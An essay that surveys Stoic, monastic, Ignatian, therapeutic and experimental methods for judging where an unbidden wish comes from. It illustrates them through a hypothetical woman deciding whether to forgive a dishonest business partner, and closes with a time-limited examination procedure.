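*How to Judge Stoic Impressions Like Epictetus*, from What Is Stoicism, quotes Epictetus's advice to tell a harsh impression, "You are an impression, and not at all the thing you appear to ..." The person should then test it, chiefly by asking whether it concerns something that is up to her. If it doesn't, she should be ready to reply that it is nothing to her. Epictetus also advised anyone tempted by a pleasure to wait a while and picture both the enjoyment and the regret that would follow.

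Mara could begin by rephrasing "I want to forgive him" as "it seems to me that I want to forgive him", and not answering Tom that evening. She could then separate what is up to her, such as whether she replies, from what isn't, such as whether he has become honest.

The test depends on the Stoic view that nothing outside a person's control is really good or bad for her. Few people would accept this about a business partner. Mara can't control whether Tom is honest, but her savings depend on it. She can still pause without applying the test. Pausing takes little effort and works whether or not she knows where the thought came from, though it won't help her find out where it came from.

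### Testing thoughts like coins

John Cassian, an early fifth-century monk, wrote down conversations with monks in the Egyptian desert. In one that New Advent publishes in translation, his friend Germanus complains that idle thoughts creep up on him. Abbot Moses answers that nobody can stop thoughts from arriving, but people can admit or reject them. He compares the mind to a water mill. The river keeps the millstone turning, but the miller decides whether to grind wheat or weeds. A monk can likewise influence his later thoughts by choosing what he reads and talks about.

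Moses says that thoughts come from God, from the devil or from ourselves, and that we should first look for a thought's source. Thoughts from ourselves include memories of what we have done or heard, so he would probably count a phrase left over from the radio as Mara's own. He then recommends testing thoughts as a money-changer tests coins, and each of his four tests has a rough equivalent for Mara.

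- *Is the metal gold?* Gilded brass represents ideas that attract people by their style. Mara could ask whether the thought still seems worth having without the broadcaster's phrasing.
- *Whose head is on it?* A usurper's head on real gold represents a true text with a false interpretation. Mara may be right to value forgiveness and wrong to think it requires her to accept Tom's offer.
- *Did the proper mint make it?* A forgery with the true king's head represents a pious plan that leads to harm, such as an extreme fast. Mara's equivalent might be a generous gesture that puts her family's savings at risk.
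- *Is it full weight?* Vanity makes a good act worth less, as rust makes a coin lighter. Mara could ask whether she mainly wants people to admire her for forgiving him.

The forgery is the hardest to recognise. Moses tells of an Abbot John who had fasted for two days and was on his way to eat when the devil appeared and apologised for having made him fast. John realised only then that the fast had been a deception, and it had already exhausted him.

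Although Moses tells the monks to find a thought's source first, his tests mostly examine what the thought recommends and where it leads. He infers the source from the results. That makes sense if good thoughts come from good sources and the monk has a reliable standard of goodness, which for Moses means Scripture and the approved teachers. Mara can't use these tests to tell whether the talk caused her wish, because the talk might have given her a good idea. But they can help her judge the wish. Moses would also have her test beliefs she accepted long ago, including her belief that she never forgives.

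### Following a thought to its end

Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century, also sorted thoughts into three kinds, but differently. According to a passage in the Jesuit Institute's *Spiritual Discernment*, he believed that only thoughts that arose from his own liberty and will were properly his, and that the rest came from a good or a bad spirit. On this view, Mara's unbidden thought would not be hers.

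His *Spiritual Exercises*, which Discerning Hearts (2011) publishes in English, contains rules for telling the two spirits apart. The most useful one for Mara is to note the beginning, middle and end of a train of thought. It is a bad sign if the thoughts end in something harmful, end in something less good than she had already planned, or take away the peace she had before. She should then retrace how they led her there, so that she will recognise the pattern next time.

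Suppose Mara's thoughts go from "I want to forgive him" to "I should show that I trust him", then to "I won't ask to see the books". The first thought is harmless, but the last is worse than her earlier plan to have an accountant check the books. When she goes back over the steps, she finds that she went wrong when she moved from forgiving to trusting.

Ignatius also advises people not to change their decisions during what he calls desolation, when they feel dark, restless and without hope, but to keep to what they had resolved the day before it began. Someone in the opposite state should think about how she will manage when it passes. He recommends telling a confessor or another experienced person about a troubling thought, because deceptive thoughts lose their power once somebody else knows about them.

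In another rule he compares the spirits' effects to drops of water. To people who are becoming better, the good spirit comes gently, like water entering a sponge, and the evil one comes noisily, like water falling on stone. For people who are becoming worse, it is the other way round. He explains that a thought enters quietly when it suits the person's disposition and noisily when it doesn't. So, even on his account, the jolt Mara felt shows only that her wish conflicts with how she is disposed. She would need to know whether her disposition is good before she could use the jolt to judge the wish.

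Two of his other signs are less reliable. He holds that only God can give consolation "without preceding cause", meaning that nothing the person perceived or thought about brought it on. But people are bad at telling whether a thought had a cause. Kvavilashvili, for example, could find no trigger for most of her mind-pops. The other sign is peace of mind, but people often feel calm after avoiding something frightening. If Mara drops her request to see the books, she may feel better only because she no longer has to confront Tom.

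### Trying words against a felt sense

Eugene Gendlin, a psychotherapist at the University of Chicago, developed a method called Focusing. As Gendlin (1984), in *The Client's Client*, describes it, the method begins with a felt sense, which is a vague bodily sense of a whole situation, usually in the throat, chest or stomach. It is fainter than an emotion. It also differs from a purely physical sensation, such as the pressure of a tight belt, because it is about something. He divides the method into six movements:

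1. The person asks what is keeping her from feeling good at the moment. She imagines putting each problem down in front of her, and then chooses one.
2. She waits for a felt sense of the whole problem. If nothing comes, she can tell herself that everything about it is fine and notice whether she feels some discomfort in response.
3. She looks for a word or image that describes the quality of the sensation, such as "heavy" or "jumpy".
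4. She repeats the word and checks it against the sensation. If it fits, she should feel a slight physical relief each time. If nothing happens, she tries another.
5. She keeps her attention on the felt sense and follows any thought or image that brings further relief.
6. She accepts what has come to her for a little while, without arguing with it or making any decision.

In one of Gendlin's examples, an angry client finds that the anger feels heavy, as though it wants to stay. After a silence the client realises, "if I stop being angry I won't do anything about it". If Mara made the same discovery, she would know she associates forgiving Tom with letting him off. A strict contract might then remove much of her resistance.

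Gendlin says a summary like this isn't enough to learn the method. According to Focusing Resources' *How To Tell If You're Focusing*, he later called the six steps "terrible" because many people got stuck in repetitive feelings and thought this was Focusing. He also warned against theorising about oneself and then mistaking the pang each theory causes for a felt sense. *Focusing-Oriented Experiential Psychotherapy* lists intellectual speculation, drowning in emotions and attacking oneself as the main obstacles.

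Gendlin had some evidence for Focusing. In recordings of therapy sessions, clients who stopped to check their words against a felt sense did better in the end than clients who didn't. This doesn't show that the checking caused their improvement, since people who were going to do well anyway may find it easier to check. It also doesn't show whether they correctly identified the causes of their feelings. Gendlin thinks a felt sense forms afresh each time rather than being recovered from the past, so Focusing isn't really designed to help Mara find out when her wish began.

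Relief at finding a word for a motive is doubtful evidence that the word fits. In the anagram experiments, an "aha" from solving a puzzle made an unrelated claim seem truer, and relief might similarly make a word seem to fit better.

### Looking for the cause of an attitude

Mara could also try causal self-interpretation. Besides telling a person what she wants, it may give her some freedom from an attitude, as Lawlor argues in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes* (2008). In one of her examples, a man leaves a conversation irritated. While he thinks "he was dismissive", his attention is on the other person. Once he thinks "I'm irritated because I believe he was dismissive", he can ask whether the belief is justified. Lawlor adds that the same holds for desires, since someone looking for the cause of a desire isn't completely absorbed in what makes its object attractive.

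She thinks there is no other way to begin with some attitudes. Her character Cora has every reason to believe that blue-eyed people are as intelligent as anyone else, but she reacts badly to them and treats them as inferior. If Cora considers only these reasons, she will say she believes in their equality and miss her prejudice. She can discover it only by asking what would explain her reactions.

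People often resist such discoveries because they want to see themselves as reasonable. Lawlor says a person can do this by inventing reasons for the belief afterwards, or by acting in ways that make it look as though she has a better one. If Mara sent Tom a warm message to prove to herself that she is forgiving, the message would be poor evidence that she is.

Lawlor makes modest claims for the method. Spinoza held that a passion stops being one as soon as we understand it clearly. Lawlor calls this dubious and says that discredited beliefs don't "simply go away". Still, the method gives a person room to question the attitude. Her argument rests on careful descriptions of ordinary experience, but she doesn't discuss the risk that a false cause might give a person the same room. If Mara blamed the radio talk for a wish that was ten years old, she could feel just as free of the wish as if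 she had been right.

None of these five writers tested whether their methods help people find the true origin of a motive. A test would need motives whose causes the experimenter already knew. For example, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" could practise Focusing before explaining why they had thought of the detergent Tide, and the experimenter could compare their explanations with those of students who hadn't practised Focusing. No one seems to have run an experiment of this kind on any of the five methods.

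### Analysing one's reasons

Psychologists have tested a more ordinary kind of examination, in which people ask themselves why they feel as they do. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one before rating it. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams and 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons.

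In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons leads people to base their choices on unhelpful criteria. Evaluating every attribute seems instead to have made the options look more alike.

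But a student who thinks about her reasons and decides that she prefers the experts' least favourite jam might be right about her own taste, which the experts don't know. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a change of attitude isn't necessarily a change for the worse, so they looked at how satisfied people were later. They let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons chose humorous posters more often than the others did, and were less pleased with their choice a few weeks later.

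In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic also found that giving reasons worsened people's judgments of advertisements, but it improved their estimates of unknown quantities. This suggests that the harm is limited to questions of taste and feeling, where the true reasons may be hard to put into words.

These findings don't show that people decide better when they stop thinking. *On making the right choice* tested the popular claim that distraction leads to better choices than deliberation. Its replication with 399 participants found no such advantage, and its meta-analysis found that earlier reports of an advantage came from small studies. The jam study was also small, so it should carry less weight than a large replication.

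Wilson and his colleagues think that analysing reasons is most likely to change an attitude when the person knows little about its object, when her feelings conflict with her beliefs, or when a reason against the attitude happens to be prominent. Mara knows Tom well, which should protect her somewhat. But her warmth conflicts with her beliefs about him, and the hidden losses are a very prominent reason to dislike him. If someone asked her to justify the warmth, she might think only of his apology, decide that it was not enough, and conclude that she didn't feel warm after all. She would do better to write down how the idea of forgiving him strikes her before she looks for reasons. She can still analyse the offer itself, since that is more like estimating a quantity.

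### When checking makes things worse

For some people, examining a thought helps keep it coming back. The gentle man who fears that he is dangerous may again picture hurting the child, to see how he feels. If he feels horror, he is relieved, but the relief soon fades because he can't be sure the horror was strong enough. If he feels nothing, he is terrified. Either way he has a reason to check again, and every check brings the image back. The relief also reinforces the checking.

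Repeated checking can also make people less sure of what they have established. In 2003 Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt asked students to operate and check gas rings on a computer-simulated stove. Students who had checked the stove many times remembered their last check about as accurately as students who had checked simulated light bulbs instead, but they found the memory less vivid and trusted it less. Adam Radomsky and colleagues later found a similar loss of confidence with a real stove. These experiments concerned memories of an action, so they are only indirect evidence about checking one's desires. Someone checking a stove can look at the dial, but a person who asks whether she "really" wants something has no comparable way to settle the matter, and asking may change how she feels.

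Inference-based therapy, which Aardema and O'Connor helped to develop, is a recent treatment based on the idea that an obsession is a doubt someone has reached by faulty reasoning. A therapist helps him retrace the steps and notice where he stopped relying on what he could see and know and began relying on what was merely possible. The gentle man might see that he went from "people have done terrible things" to "I might be about to" without any evidence about himself. The aim is for him to dismiss the doubt as baseless, so he doesn't have to keep investigating it.

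In a 2022 trial of 111 people with OCD, Aardema and colleagues compared this therapy with a mindfulness programme and with a cognitive therapy aimed at the significance people attached to their thoughts. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference in overall severity between them. Wolf and colleagues compared the therapy with standard cognitive behavioural therapy in a 2024 trial of 197 people. Both groups improved. It was unclear whether the newer treatment was somewhat less effective, but patients tolerated it better. Neither trial had an untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come with time. Both trials measured symptoms, so they can't show that the patients found the true origins of their obsessions.

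Ignatius knew from experience that checking can be dangerous. According to his autobiography, he was tormented for months by sins he had already confessed, and kept confessing them again. A confessor ordered him not to confess anything from his past unless it was quite clear. This didn't help, because everything seemed quite clear to him. He recovered only when he resolved not to confess past sins at all. A rule that lets people reopen a question whenever they feel strongly enough about it will fail when it is most needed, because the doubt itself produces the strong feeling.

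So an examination needs a limit that the person sets beforehand and that doesn't depend on how certain she feels. Someone whose thoughts are causing serious distress, or who can't stop checking, should see a therapist who treats OCD instead of using a procedure like the one that follows.

### A procedure for Mara

We put together the procedure below from these methods and the research on unbidden thoughts. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some steps have much better support than others.

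| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Check the concept against the question | An argument about what relevance is, with slight support from the finding that reasons improve estimates |
| List recent triggers | Good evidence that exposure can bring a word to mind, but none that people list the right triggers |
| See whether the motive returns without them and in other moods | A reasonable inference that nobody has tested directly |
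| Ask someone who knows her | Some evidence that outsiders explain people's judgments about as well as they do themselves |
| Question the self-concept equally | A philosophical argument about the symmetry problem |
| Decide what the motive may influence meanwhile | Practical good sense, and the advice of Epictetus and Ignatius |
| Stop | Experiments on repeated checking, and clinical experience with OCD |

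Suppose Tom wants an answer in three weeks. Mara gives herself two weeks to examine her motive and writes the end date in her diary before she does anything else.

She begins with the offer. She has already worked out that forgiving Tom would affect whether they could share an office, but not whether the business is sound. She writes this down in two sentences so that she won't have to work it out again each time the word seems important. If forgiveness had not affected her decision, she could have signed or refused without examining the wish.

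Next she spends ten minutes listing what might have prompted the thought: the radio talk, Tom's letter with the offer, and a wedding invitation from her brother. She doesn't try to decide which one was responsible. She will use the list to help interpret what happens over the following days, and she accepts that it is probably incomplete.

She makes a note only when the wish to forgive him comes to her by itself, recording the date, what she was doing and her mood. She doesn't ask herself every evening whether she still wants to forgive him, because the question would itself be a trigger. Suppose the wish comes seven times in two weeks, twice after a mention of the programme. The other five times she can find no reminder of it, and on two of those she is tired and irritable. This is some evidence that neither the talk nor a passing good mood is sustaining the wish. The evidence would be weaker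 if she had been dreading the wish, because fear of a thought can be enough to make it return. If the wish had come only late at night after a sad film, she would have good reason to attribute it to her mood.

She also imagines telling Tom that she forgives him, once on a good day and once on a bad day. She pictures the hidden invoices as well as his apology, as Brandt's test would require. Each time, she writes down her first reaction before she looks for an explanation. The idea appeals to her on both days, though on the bad day she notices that she would rather not work with him afterwards.

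Before Mara tells her sister "I think I want to forgive Tom", she asks what she herself has said about him over the past year. Otherwise her sister would probably respond with her own opinion of Tom. Her sister remembers Mara asking in March whether his mother was out of hospital. One kind question is modest evidence, but it dates from well before the talk and Mara had forgotten it. Asking for incidents also makes it harder for her sister to declare that forgiveness is or isn't "the real you". Mara asks only once, because going back every few days to hear the same answer would be seeking reassurance and would teach her nothing new.

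She examines her resentment in the same way, noting each time during the two weeks that she felt like getting even with Tom. Three of the four times came after she had been looking through the old accounts, so in that period her anger depended on reminders at least as much as the wish did. This doesn't discredit the anger, since the accounts contain a good reason for it. But she can't dismiss the wish because it had a trigger and still treat the anger as simply her own. She also asks what evidence, apart from one childhood quarrel, she has for her belief that she never forgives.

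Meanwhile, she has to decide what the wish may influence. She lets it affect small things that are easy to undo, so she answers Tom's letter politely and agrees to meet him for coffee. She does not let it affect how much she invests, what the contract says or whether the accountant sees the books. The same limits apply to her anger, so she doesn't send the refusal she drafts on the bad day. Ignatius warned mainly against changing course when one feels low, but people also make rash promises when they feel warmly toward someone. If Tom had needed an answer by Friday, she would have had to decide from the business case alone, or turn him down because she couldn't check it in time.

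On the closing date, she writes down her conclusions. She probably wants to make peace with Tom, and the wish probably began before the talk. She doesn't know what started it. She seems to want peace more than she wants the partnership, which she hadn't realised when the thought first came to her.

Then she stops. She will reopen the question only if she learns something new from outside, such as from an old letter or from the way Tom behaves when she asks for the accounts. She may well wake up one night feeling that she got it wrong, and if she does, she can write down the date and go back to sleep.
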